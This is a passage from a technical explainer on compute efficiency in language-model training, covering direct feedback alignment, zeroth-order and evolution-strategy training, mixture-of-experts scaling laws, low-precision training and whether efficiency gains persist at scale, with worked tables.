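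3. The loss of both methods at the same N and D, with the learning rate and other settings tuned separately for each. This gives q. An error of 1% in q changes the gain by almost 6%, so repeat the runs with different random seeds.
4. The same comparison at several model sizes, over as wide a range of compute as possible. A steady rise or fall in q points to a different exponent or a higher floor.
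5. The irreducible loss E, fitted to the old method's runs and used for both methods when calculating q.
6. The gain with the rest of the intended training recipe in place. Gains often overlap: *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a combined gain of 7.9 for a set of improvements whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7.
7. Peak memory, to check that the larger model fits and to find out whether the developer can stop recomputing activations.
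8. The amount of unique text available for balanced growth.
9. One larger run with the new method, to test the prediction before committing the full budget.

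## Training methods that replace backpropagation

Researchers have tested direct feedback alignment on language models more thoroughly than other substitutes for backpropagation. Filipovich and colleagues used it to train transformers of several sizes and fitted a scaling law to the results, by their account the first for any alternative to backpropagation. Researchers have tested most other substitutes only on much smaller language models, on images, or for fine-tuning models already trained with backpropagation.

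### How direct feedback alignment works

Where backpropagation multiplies the error by each layer's own weights in turn, direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland proposed in 2016, multiplies the final error by random numbers. One training step goes as follows:

1. The forward pass produces the predictions, as usual.
2. The program computes the error at the output, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct token.
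3. It multiplies this error by a matrix of random numbers, drawn before training and never changed.
4. At each layer, it scales the result by the slope of the layer's activation function (the non-linear function applied to the layer's outputs) and multiplies it by the layer's inputs. This gives the weight changes.

No layer has to wait for another layer's error, so all of them can update at once.

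Random feedback can, surprisingly, train a network because the network's weights adapt to the feedback. For example, a single unit in the middle of the network might feed the output through a weight w and receive its error through a random number b. Backpropagation would use w in place of b, so the two methods push the unit in the same direction only if w and b have the same sign. If b is positive, training lowers the unit's value when the output is too high and raises it when the output is too low. The unit's value is then low when the output is too high, so the ordinary update for w increases w. Over time w takes on the sign of b, and the random feedback starts to resemble the true error. This process is the "alignment" in the method's name. Researchers can measure it as the angle between the weight changes that the two methods would make, and better-aligned networks usually perform better.

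This reduces training compute from 6ND to about 4ND. If all layers share one random matrix, multiplying by it adds less than half a percent of the compute of a forward pass in a 24-layer transformer.

### The scaling study

Filipovich and colleagues trained transformers with 57 to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of English web text. They wanted to know whether direct feedback alignment is better than backpropagation at every compute budget, only at large budgets, only at small ones, or never. Julien Launay, one of the researchers, had led a 2020 paper arguing that the method scales to modern tasks and architectures.

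The basic method works poorly on transformers, so they made four changes:

- They took the error just before the last layer, where it has 576 to 1,408 numbers instead of one for each of the 51,200 tokens in the vocabulary.
- They sent the random feedback only to the top of each block of layers and used backpropagation inside the block.
- They ignored the residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it, when passing the feedback down through a block. This kept the random signal from reaching the attention layers directly.
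- They used one activation function in the forward pass and the slope of a smoother one in the backward pass.

They also searched for the best optimiser settings for each method separately. As a control, they trained models in which only the last block learned and the other blocks stayed random. Direct feedback alignment did clearly better than this control, so the earlier blocks were learning something useful.

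It lost to backpropagation at every budget. The fitted exponents, which apply to the total loss without a floor, were:

| Method | Exponent | Fall in loss from 10× compute | Compute needed for a 10% lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.071 | 15% | 4.4× |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.040 | 9% | 14× |
| Training only the last block | 0.019 | 4% | 260× |

(The last two columns follow from the exponents.)

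The lower exponent hurts direct feedback alignment more than a constant disadvantage would, because the method falls further behind as compute grows. With these exponents, its compute-equivalent gain shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time compute grows tenfold. Even if it started with a threefold advantage over backpropagation, it would lose that advantage once compute had grown about 12 times.

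The comparison favoured direct feedback alignment in two ways. First, it counted 4ND operations for the method, which leaves out the backpropagation inside each block. The appendix by Filipovich and colleagues puts the full count at about 6ND, so the version they trained saves almost no operations. Second, they repeated the comparison with an assumed count of 2ND, as if a special processor did everything except the forward pass and its operations didn't count. Backpropagation still did better at every compute budget. The assumption helps so little because halving the count is like doubling the compute, which lowers the loss by less than 3% with an exponent of 0.040.

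The fit has no term for irreducible loss, which probably also makes direct feedback alignment look closer to backpropagation than it is. If both methods have the same irreducible loss, it makes up a larger share of backpropagation's lower total, so leaving it out reduces backpropagation's exponent by more. The true gap between the exponents for reducible loss would then be larger than the fitted gap between 0.071 and 0.040. Direct feedback alignment could also have a higher irreducible loss, which would be hard to distinguish from a slower fall in reducible loss over such a narrow range of sizes.

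The paper's fitted exponents are usable, but its printed constants are not. The paper gives the loss as (C_c × C)^α, with a negative α and with compute C in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). At one petaflop-day, close to the compute of the largest run, the printed values give a loss of 0.56 nats for backpropagation and 0.37 for direct feedback alignment. Both are implausibly low, and backpropagation should have the lower loss. Changing the formula to (C_c / C)^α, with a positive α, corrects the order and gives losses of 1.80 and 2.68. But 1.80 still looks too low for such small models. The refitted Chinchilla equation gives 2.58 for 509 million parameters and 30 billion tokens, though for different text. Calculating losses from this fit would first require checking the constants against the curves plotted in the paper.

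Filipovich and colleagues acknowledge that new techniques might make direct feedback alignment work better on transformers, and that it might suit simpler architectures. They did not test other alternatives to backpropagation, such as training each layer on its own objective. They also did not fully explore learning-rate schedules or model shapes, although they doubt that doing so would close such a large gap. Their largest run used less than a six-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so nobody knows whether the exponents hold at that scale. But the gap was widening as the models grew, and a developer would need a good reason to expect that trend to reverse.

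### A trainable version of the feedback

A layer's output affects the final error differently for different inputs, because the later layers are non-linear. Backpropagation accounts for this, but the random matrix, which is the same for every input, doesn't. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matrix with a small trainable network at each layer. This network learns to predict the correct answer directly from the layer's output, so it stands in for all the later layers. Its slopes, which change with the input, convert the final error into an error for the layer.

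They tested the idea on image classification. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the accuracies were:

| Network | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 51.4% | 36.0% | 47.9% |
| AlexNet | 61.3% | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-32, split into 4 modules | 68.0% | 27.2% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-32, split into 16 modules | 68.0% | 15.2% | 50.5% |

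The modules are the parts of the network that can update in parallel. The nonlinear version is a large improvement and matches backpropagation on AlexNet. But on the deeper ResNet-32 it falls 13 to 18 points short, and the gap is larger when more modules update in parallel.

Lin and colleagues did not train language models, so their results cannot show how the method compares with backpropagation on text at equal compute. The main benefit they describe is that layers spend less time idle because they no longer wait for each other. However, the small networks add operations. In a language model, these could take a lot of compute, because each small network would have to predict a token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, unless researchers found a way to shrink the output as Filipovich and colleagues did.

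Lin and colleagues also tested PEPITA, which sends the error back to the input and runs a second forward pass. It was less accurate than plain direct feedback alignment on both networks where they tried it. They mention several other substitutes, including Forward-Forward, which compares how the layers respond to real and false examples, and methods that give every layer its own local objective. They think local objectives make training more parallel but often perform worse because nothing coordinates the layers.

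### Estimating the gradient from forward passes

Zeroth-order methods train with forward passes alone, by comparing the loss after small random changes to the weights. The common version, SPSA, picks a random sign for each parameter, then measures the loss with all parameters shifted from their original values by a small step ε in the direction of their signs, and again with all of them shifted the opposite way. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2ε, is the slope in that random direction. Multiplying the slope by each parameter's sign gives an estimate of the gradient.

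For example, a model might have two parameters whose true slopes are 3 and 1. If both move up, the measured slope is 3 + 1 = 4 and the estimate is (4, 4). If the first moves up and the second down, the measured slope is 3 − 1 = 2 and the estimate is (2, −2). Each estimate is poor, but their average is (3, 1), the true slopes.

A single loss difference mixes the effects of all the parameters, so the estimate gets noisier as the model grows. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, give the size of the error for small ε. With M parameters and n random directions, the average squared error, as a multiple of the squared length of the true gradient, is

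(M − 1)/n.

In the example, this is 1 for a single direction. For 8.33 million parameters and 64 directions, it is about 130,000. Training can still make progress because the errors partly cancel over many small steps.

To keep the error constant, the number of directions n must grow in proportion to the model size M. The compute for each forward pass also grows in proportion to M, so the compute per step grows with the square of the model size. This makes it much harder to use the memory savings to train a larger model. Each direction takes 4 operations per parameter per token, so 64 directions take 256, compared with 6 for backpropagation. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the main example, matching the error of the small model would take about 540,000 directions, or more than 2 million operations per parameter per token.

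Evolution strategies work on the same principle. They create randomly altered copies of the model, score each one, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which makes these methods much faster on ordinary processors. Normally each copy needs its own full set of random changes, and the processor spends most of its time moving them in and out of memory. EGGROLL instead builds the changes to each weight matrix from two thin matrices, which reduces the random numbers per copy from 67 million to about 16,000 for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. All copies can then share the main multiplication, and the method reaches up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

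With EGGROLL, each evaluation takes little compute, but training still needs many of them. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters grows and the random changes shrink. For a model that backpropagation can train, evolution strategies therefore mostly give a noisy estimate of the gradient that backpropagation computes exactly. They are more attractive for models without a usable gradient, such as those that compute only with integers.

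### Pretraining without a backward pass

Sarkar and colleagues pretrained such a model to predict text one byte at a time. It was a recurrent network with about 4.9 million parameters, all stored as 8-bit integers. Trained with a population of 1,048,576, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte (2.36 nats). A transformer with the same width and number of layers, trained with backpropagation on equally large batches of text, reached 3.58 bits per byte (2.48 nats).

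Evolution strategies used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation to get this apparent win. Each batch had only 16 passages, so about 65,000 copies of the model processed every passage. That took roughly 130,000 operations per parameter per byte, about 22,000 times as many as backpropagation needs. The gap in GPU-hours is smaller, probably because 8-bit arithmetic is fast and because backpropagation on 16 short passages leaves most of a processor idle.

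The baseline transformer was also weak because it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent rather than Adam, and it differed from the other model in architecture and number format. At best, the experiment suggests that a developer with very little text and a lot of compute could lower the loss by evaluating more copies, but it doesn't show that the method saves compute.

Chaubard and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained recurrent networks with about 8.4 million parameters on educational web text, again one byte at a time. To reduce the noise, they divided the model into smaller experts, each trained separately on its own part of the text. With two experts, each gradient estimate covers only half the parameters, so the squared error is about half as large. At around 150 GPU-hours, the results were:

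| Model | Directions per step | Steps | Text processed (million bytes) | Test loss (nats per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 64 | 65,000 per expert | 8,500 | 1.76 |
| Single model | 64 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 2.00 |
| Single model | 256 | 1,320 | 87 | 2.11 |
| Single model | 1,024 | 839 | 55 | 2.00 |
| Single model, EGGROLL | 1,048,576 copies | 7,400 | 190 | 2.21 |

(The amounts of text follow from the number of steps, the batch size and the length of the passages.)

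Measuring more directions makes each step more accurate but leaves time for fewer steps, and it didn't lower the loss in these runs. Two experts did better than any single model. Their training took about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual count, enough for backpropagation to process 43 times as much text.

They also trained models of the same sizes with backpropagation. At about 100 GPU-hours, the validation losses in nats per byte were:

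| Model | Zeroth-order training | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| Two experts | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| Eight experts | 2.02 | 1.18 |

With two experts, the typical probability of the correct next byte was 16% after zeroth-order training and 35% after backpropagation. At roughly four bytes per token, the difference in loss is about 3 nats per token. By comparison, a perfect learning algorithm that needed only a forward pass would gain less than 0.03 nats in the main example.

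Zeroth-order training remained worse than backpropagation even with far more compute. The longest zeroth-order run trained 256 small experts for 41,900 GPU-hours and reached a validation loss of 1.71, while backpropagation brought the single model to 1.02 after 50 GPU-hours. Dividing the model into experts helped zeroth-order training by reducing noise, but it made the loss worse under backpropagation, which doesn't have that noise.

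These experiments were small and used one collection of text, and the hardware and training settings differed between the two methods. Chaubard and colleagues ran most configurations only once. When they tuned the zeroth-order runs over three random seeds, the best learning rate in every search was the lowest one they tried, so better settings may exist. No one has fitted exponents for the two methods side by side, as Filipovich and colleagues did for direct feedback alignment. But better tuning would have to make up a very large difference, and the noise formula predicts that larger models will be harder to train this way. Chaubard and colleagues conclude that their recipes show no training advantage over backpropagation on this task.

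### Fine-tuning is a different case

Zeroth-order methods do much better at fine-tuning. In a separate paper, Chaubard and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their method reached 94.5% accuracy in 70 steps and 179,000 forward passes. MeZO, an earlier zeroth-order method, reached 91.4% with about 200,000 forward passes. Fine-tuning with backpropagation scored either 2.5 or 3.1 points lower than Chaubard's method, as the paper gives both figures in different passages.

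Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation, for fine-tuning models to solve reasoning problems. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO when both methods ran on the same hardware for the same time. On five sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4% with either EGGROLL or reinforcement learning, though the reinforcement learning figure came from another group's paper.

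EGGROLL's advantage comes partly from using less memory. In the arithmetic experiment, one processor could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate many answers before it can learn from them, so a method that relies on forward passes is at less of a disadvantage than in pretraining.

The memory savings can make it possible to fine-tune a larger model. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune a model with 14 billion parameters. GRPO was not feasible for this model on their hardware because Adam's running averages took up too much memory. The model's score on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13% to 30% after 12 hours on 32 processors.

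None of these fine-tuning results carry over to pretraining, because the models had already learned language through backpropagation and needed only a comparatively small adjustment. Accuracy on a narrow task also can't be used to estimate q, the factor by which a method changes the reducible loss. A developer who wants to estimate the gain from a larger pretrained model therefore needs to measure q in pretraining runs. In the language-model comparisons so far, no replacement for backpropagation has had a compute-equivalent gain above 1.

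## Mixture-of-experts models and low-precision training

Two methods let developers train more parameters with the same compute while still using backpropagation. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Low-precision training represents each parameter with fewer bits, so that suitable hardware can multiply them faster. With either method, an extra parameter usually lowers the loss by less than it would in a dense model (one that uses every parameter for every token) trained with 16-bit numbers. To predict the loss, a developer therefore replaces N in the scaling equation with the effective parameter count, which is the size of the dense 16-bit model that would reach the same loss.

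### How routing works

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces such a layer with many small networks, the experts, and a router that chooses among them:

1. The router, a small matrix, calculates a score for each expert from the numbers that represent the token.
2. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores.
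3. Only those experts process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores.

Many designs also include a shared expert that processes every token.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a mixture-of-experts model called Ling-mini-beta. It uses 12 of its 384 experts plus a shared expert for each token, so only 0.855 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters are active. Experts that the router doesn't select for a token are skipped in both the forward and backward passes. The 6 operations per parameter per token therefore apply only to active parameters, and C ≈ 6 × N_active × D. Training Ling-mini-beta takes about 5 billion operations per token, compared with 105 billion if it used all its parameters.

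The router can also fail by sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others with little training data. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) builds on a common remedy that adds a bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the program raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowers it for those that received too many. The bias affects which experts the layer selects, but not how it weights their outputs.

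### An early law with a fixed amount of data

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) treats parameter count and compute as two independent variables, because routing allows either to change without the other. It derives an effective parameter count along which all its models improved at the same rate. The experiments compared three routing methods and included models with hundreds of experts and hundreds of billions of parameters.

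Clark and colleagues (2022) concluded that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models shrinks as models grow and disappears above a certain size. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that all the models had trained on the same number of tokens, which could understate the benefit of adding experts.

Later measurements support the objection. Tian and colleagues fitted equations for the best split of compute between training tokens and compute per token, for both mixture-of-experts and dense models. At 10²² FLOP, the equations give a mixture-of-experts model about 1.8 times as many tokens as a dense one, and correspondingly less compute per token. A fixed token count would therefore leave the mixture-of-experts models undertrained. In a direct comparison, Ling-mini-beta also learned more slowly than a dense model at first and caught up only later in training.

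### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues measure the advantage of a mixture-of-experts design as its efficiency leverage:

EL = C_dense / C_MoE,

where both models reach the same loss. This is the compute-equivalent gain, with the dense model as the old method. If both models train on the same tokens, the leverage is also roughly the ratio of their sizes, which gives the effective parameter count:

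N_eff ≈ EL × N_active.

They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first found good learning rates, batch sizes and token counts for both kinds of model, then varied one design choice at a time, at compute budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The activation ratio A, the share of experts that each token uses, mattered most. Enlarging the pool from 2 experts to 256, with compute per token held constant, lowered A from 100% to 0.8%, and the lowest ratio gave the lowest loss at every budget. Expert size also mattered. As the same parameters were split into more and smaller experts, the loss fell and then rose again. It was lowest when the granularity G, defined as twice the model's width divided by the expert's width, was between 8 and 12. Other choices had little effect, though one shared expert usually helped.

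Their equation combines these results:

EL = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 log C − 0.117 log G + 0.0167 (log G)²), with Â ≈ A + 0.0163.

Logarithms to base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce their main prediction. The constant 0.0163 limits the benefit of ever larger pools. At 10²² FLOP and a granularity of 12, leverage can't exceed about 14.5 however many experts the model has. The equation gives the following values at that granularity:

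| Experts used per token | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11 | 18 |

Leverage grows with compute, the opposite of what Clark and colleagues found. With 3.1% of experts active, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies leverage by about 1.26. The last column extrapolates far beyond the experiments, since Chinchilla's compute budget is almost 2,000 times their largest. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. Under those conditions, leverage would stay about the same as compute grows.

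Tian and colleagues tested the prediction at 10²² FLOP by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model has 7.1 times as many active parameters, close to the predicted leverage. At the end of training, the two losses differed by about 0.01 nats or less. The paper describes Ling-mini-beta as ahead in one passage and as nearly matching the dense model in another. Ling-mini-beta's average benchmark score was 45.5, against 44.0 for the dense model. It did much worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, with 35.7 against 48.0, but much better on one of the programming tests.

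The test supports a rough leverage of 6 or 7 better than it supports a precise figure. By the refitted Chinchilla equation, a difference of 0.01 nats in loss is equivalent to a change of about 15% in the dense model's size. The sevenfold ratio also omits the attention operations that use no parameters. Including them at a context of 8,192 tokens, which both models support, would lower the saving in operations to about sixfold.

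### The main example with experts

Suppose the developer in the main example keeps the compute at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP but replaces the dense 70-billion-parameter model with a mixture-of-experts model. The new model has a leverage of 7 and about 20 total parameters for each active one, the same ratio as Ling-mini-beta.

| | Dense | Experts, same tokens | Experts, more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion | 28 billion |
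| Total parameters | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 580 billion |
| Effective parameters | 70 billion | 490 billion | 198 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Predicted loss (nats) | 1.974 | 1.934 | 1.928 |

With the same active parameters and tokens, the parameter term shrinks from 0.0815 to 0.0414 nats, so the loss falls by 0.040 nats. This reduction is probably an upper limit, because the model is trained on only 3 tokens per effective parameter.

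The last column uses the best split for an effective count of 7 × N_active. The loss falls by 0.046 nats, the same reduction a dense model would get from seven times the compute, but the developer needs about two and a half times as much text. If the leverage at this budget were 10.9, as the equation predicts, the loss would fall by 0.054 nats.

Training for more than one epoch may be a poor way to make up for the missing text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.5 billion total parameters and found that the mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data. A developer whose model needs several passes over a fixed supply of text should expect less than the prediction in the middle column.

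Even so, a gain of 0.04 to 0.05 nats is larger than the 0.028 nats that a perfect learning algorithm with no backward pass would give.

### What the 2026 laws change

Newer scaling laws give more weight to the parameters that a token doesn't use. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameter count alone predicted the loss with an R² of 0.926 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.641 for active parameter count alone.

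Sarkar, Tang and Zha put total parameters directly into the loss equation. They trained models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total, and fitted

L = a/N_total^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ × N_total^γ × G^η) + e.

S is the sparsity, the fraction of parameters not used for a given token, and G again measures how finely the design splits its experts, but with a slightly different definition. More total parameters lower the loss, while higher sparsity raises it. At a fixed compute budget, the effect of more parameters outweighed that of higher sparsity throughout the range they tested, so the sparsest design always had the lowest predicted loss. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding.

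The third term doesn't shrink as the model or the data grow, so a sparse model has a higher loss floor than a dense one. With the fitted coefficients, the floor is about 0.08 nats higher at 95% sparsity. Taken literally, the fit implies that dense models would eventually reach a lower loss, though only at tens of trillions of active parameters. This conclusion is weak because the data determine only combinations of these coefficients, not each one separately.

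Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, argue that designs should be compared on more than operations per token. They separately account for active parameters, which the processor must read for each token, and total parameters, which the machines must store. In one comparison, three designs with nearly the same operations per token had between 5.3 and 10.0 billion total parameters.

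They trained more than 670 models at six budgets, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The loss was nearly flat between 18 and 25 total parameters per active one, and rose sharply as the ratio approached 1. Here the best ratio lies inside the tested range rather than at its edge, because they always used 8 of 288 experts and changed the ratio only by moving compute between the experts and the rest of the model. Their results therefore describe how much of a model should consist of experts, but not how large the pool of experts should be.

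They also found that width mattered less at larger budgets, where a broader range of widths came within 0.1% of the lowest loss. This gives developers with larger budgets more freedom to choose dimensions that suit the hardware. Small test runs are more sensitive to width, so a poor shape in those runs can distort a fitted scaling law.

### Memory and communication

A mixture-of-experts model saves compute but not memory, because the machines must hold every expert. At 16 bytes per parameter, Ling-mini-beta needs 280 GB for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while the dense model it matches needs 98 GB. In the main example, the model with 1.4 trillion parameters needs about 23 TB and the version with 28 billion active parameters needs about 9 TB, compared with 1.1 TB for the dense 70-billion-parameter model.

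Models of this size spread their experts over many processors. At every expert layer, tokens have to be sent to the processors that hold their experts, and the results sent back. Each expert also receives only a few tokens at a time, and the resulting small matrix multiplications leave much of the hardware idle. Sarkar, Tang and Zha warn that treating the experts' work as one large multiplication can overestimate its efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

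They built a model of these delays from measurements on real hardware and combined it with their loss equation. On 512 processors with a budget of 10²² FLOP, the sparsest design had the lowest loss but took 1.70 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one. Splitting the experts as finely as possible took 2.66 times as long. For 32 processors running for five days, the best design had an intermediate sparsity, with a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest design's. They then trained models with up to 250 billion total parameters and found, as predicted, that the ranking of designs changed when they counted hardware time instead of operations.

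A slowdown of 1.70 would reduce a leverage of 7 to about 4.1. In the main example, the gain would then be 0.035 nats instead of 0.046. The true slowdown could be larger, because the baseline design was itself a mixture of experts.

### Fewer bits per number

Training usually represents weights and activations as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation rounds them to a coarser set of values. A number can take 256 values with 8 bits, 16 values with 4 bits, and two values with 1 bit. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, and hardware built for them can do roughly twice as many multiplications per second each time the number of bits halves.

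Quantising only the weights saves memory but no training compute, because processors generally need both inputs to a multiplication in the same format. To save compute, the developer also has to quantise the activations. The saving in training memory is small, because 8-bit working weights remove only one of the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

Developers can also round a model's weights after training. This reduces the resources needed to run the model but doesn't free any compute for training a larger one. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding does more damage to models trained on more tokens and less damage to larger models. Beyond a certain point, more training makes the rounded model worse. A possible reason is that longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it.

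### An effective parameter count for low precision

For rounding during training, Kumar and colleagues keep the Chinchilla equation and replace N with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv)).

The three values of P are the numbers of bits for the weights, the activations and the stored values that attention uses. Each γ measures how sensitive that part of the model is to rounding. If all three use the same number of bits, the equation is approximately

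N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³.

Removing a bit raises the loss only slightly at high precision, but the increase grows quickly as the precision P gets small. The equation was fitted to more than 465 training runs, using models with 30 to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens, and its predictions were tested on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

They assume that the cost of an operation is proportional to the number of bits, so that C = (6/16)NDP. For a fixed budget, the best precision is the one at which 1% more bits and 1% more parameters lower the loss equally. With x = P/γ, this condition becomes

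eˣ = 1 + 3x,

which gives x ≈ 1.9. Neither N, D nor C appears in it, so the best precision is the same at every budget. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits.

That optimum implies a γ of about 3.9. The effective parameter count is then about 95% of N at 16 bits, 66% at 8 bits and 26% at 4 bits. This is consistent with the paper's warning that training below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large.

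In the main example, 8-bit training would double the N × D possible with the same compute budget but reduce the effective parameters to 0.69 times the 16-bit figure (66% divided by 95%). The compute-equivalent gain is 2 × 0.69 = 1.38, which lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats. Even this may be optimistic, because the experiments rounded numbers only in the forward pass, while the compute formula assumes savings in the backward pass too. If the backward pass stays at 16 bits, an 8-bit forward pass reduces the compute from 6 units to 5. The gain is then 1.2 × 0.69 = 0.83, so the developer would do better with 16 bits.

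### Better rounding at 1 to 4 bits

The damage depends on the rounding method as well as the number of bits. Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, reduced it with three changes:

- Before rounding, the program mixes the numbers with a fixed transformation (the Hadamard transform), which spreads out extreme values that would otherwise fit the grid badly.
- It spaces the grid to minimise the average rounding error for a bell-shaped distribution.
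- In the backward pass, it ignores the gradient for numbers with a large rounding error, because that gradient is unreliable.

They trained models with 30 to 800 million parameters, mostly on 100 tokens per parameter, and fitted one effective-parameter multiplier for each precision. Dividing the multiplier by the number of bits shows how many effective parameters a given amount of resources for running the model provides. The last column gives this ratio relative to its value at 16 bits.

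| Bits | Effective parameters per parameter | Effective parameters for the same running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The 8-bit models had no measurable drop in performance, and 4 bits gave the best performance for the resources used. Training remained stable even at 1 bit, but a 1-bit model would need 50 times as many parameters to match a 16-bit one.

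Panferov and colleagues looked for the best precision for running a finished model, whereas Kumar and colleagues looked for the best precision for training one. The difference matters because QuEST does the backward pass's multiplications in 16 bits, so lower precision reduces the compute needed for at most a third of the training operations. A 4-bit forward pass therefore lowers total training compute from 6 units to 4.5, a reduction by a factor of 1.33.

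The next table applies the QuEST multipliers to the main example and divides the saving equally between parameters and tokens. It treats the 8-bit multiplier as 1. The last two rows hold only if the backward pass could use the same precision without further damage, which the QuEST experiments didn't test.

| Precision | Saving in compute | Parameters | Effective parameters | Tokens | Change in loss (nats) |
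|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, forward pass only | 1.2× | 77 billion | 77 billion | 1.5 trillion | −0.005 |
| 4 bits, forward pass only | 1.33× | 81 billion | 57 billion | 1.6 trillion | +0.002 |
| 8 bits, both passes | 2× | 99 billion | 99 billion | 2.0 trillion | −0.018 |
| 4 bits, both passes | 4× | 140 billion | 98 billion | 2.8 trillion | −0.026 |

With a 16-bit backward pass, 4-bit training makes the model slightly worse for the same compute, because it reduces the effective parameter count by more than the saved compute can restore. Most of the potential gain depends on a backward pass that uses less compute. The multipliers also come from models less than an eightieth the size of the example model.

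Actual speedups also fall short of the ideal factor of 4. When Panferov and colleagues timed 4-bit layers of the size found in a 7-billion-parameter model, the layers ran 2.3 to 3.9 times as fast as 16-bit ones. If the backward pass sped up by the same factors, the gain in the last row would be between 0.013 and 0.026 nats. Their complete 800-million-parameter model processed text only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, even with large batches, because rounding and other overheads take up a larger share of the time when the multiplications are smaller.

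## Whether an efficiency gain persists at larger scale

Developers usually measure a new method's compute saving on models much smaller than the one they plan to build. That saving can shrink or grow as models get larger, although the simplest forecast treats it as a fixed multiplier on compute.

### Why a gain can change with scale

An efficiency gain persists at larger scale if the method cuts compute by the same fraction at every model size, but shrinks if the method fixes a problem that mainly affects small models. For example, a shorter learning-rate warmup would have saved much of the compute Kaplan and colleagues used to train their small models, but would hardly have mattered for a model trained on a trillion tokens. A gain also shrinks if developers tuned the method's settings on small models and those settings don't suit larger ones.

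An efficiency gain grows with scale when the method makes better use of added capacity. Ramani and Jain (2026) simulated this in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, using a simplified regression problem with a few strong patterns and many weak ones. Plain gradient descent learns the weak patterns slowly, so a larger model leaves much of its extra capacity unused. Preconditioned optimisers rescale each update so that the model learns weak patterns at closer to the same speed as strong ones. When the patterns were about as unequal in strength as those in natural language, error fell as a power of model size, with exponents of 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. The exponents were closer together when the patterns were more equal.

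The largest of these models had only 5,000 trainable parameters. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

### The constant-multiplier assumption

Many forecasts assume that better algorithms multiply compute by a constant factor each year, whatever the size of the model. Ho and colleagues estimated this factor from about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using their losses on three standard collections of text. They fitted a Chinchilla-type equation in which the effective parameters and effective data grow with the publication year Y:

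N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

If newer models do better than expected from their size and data alone, the fit gives higher values for a and b. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

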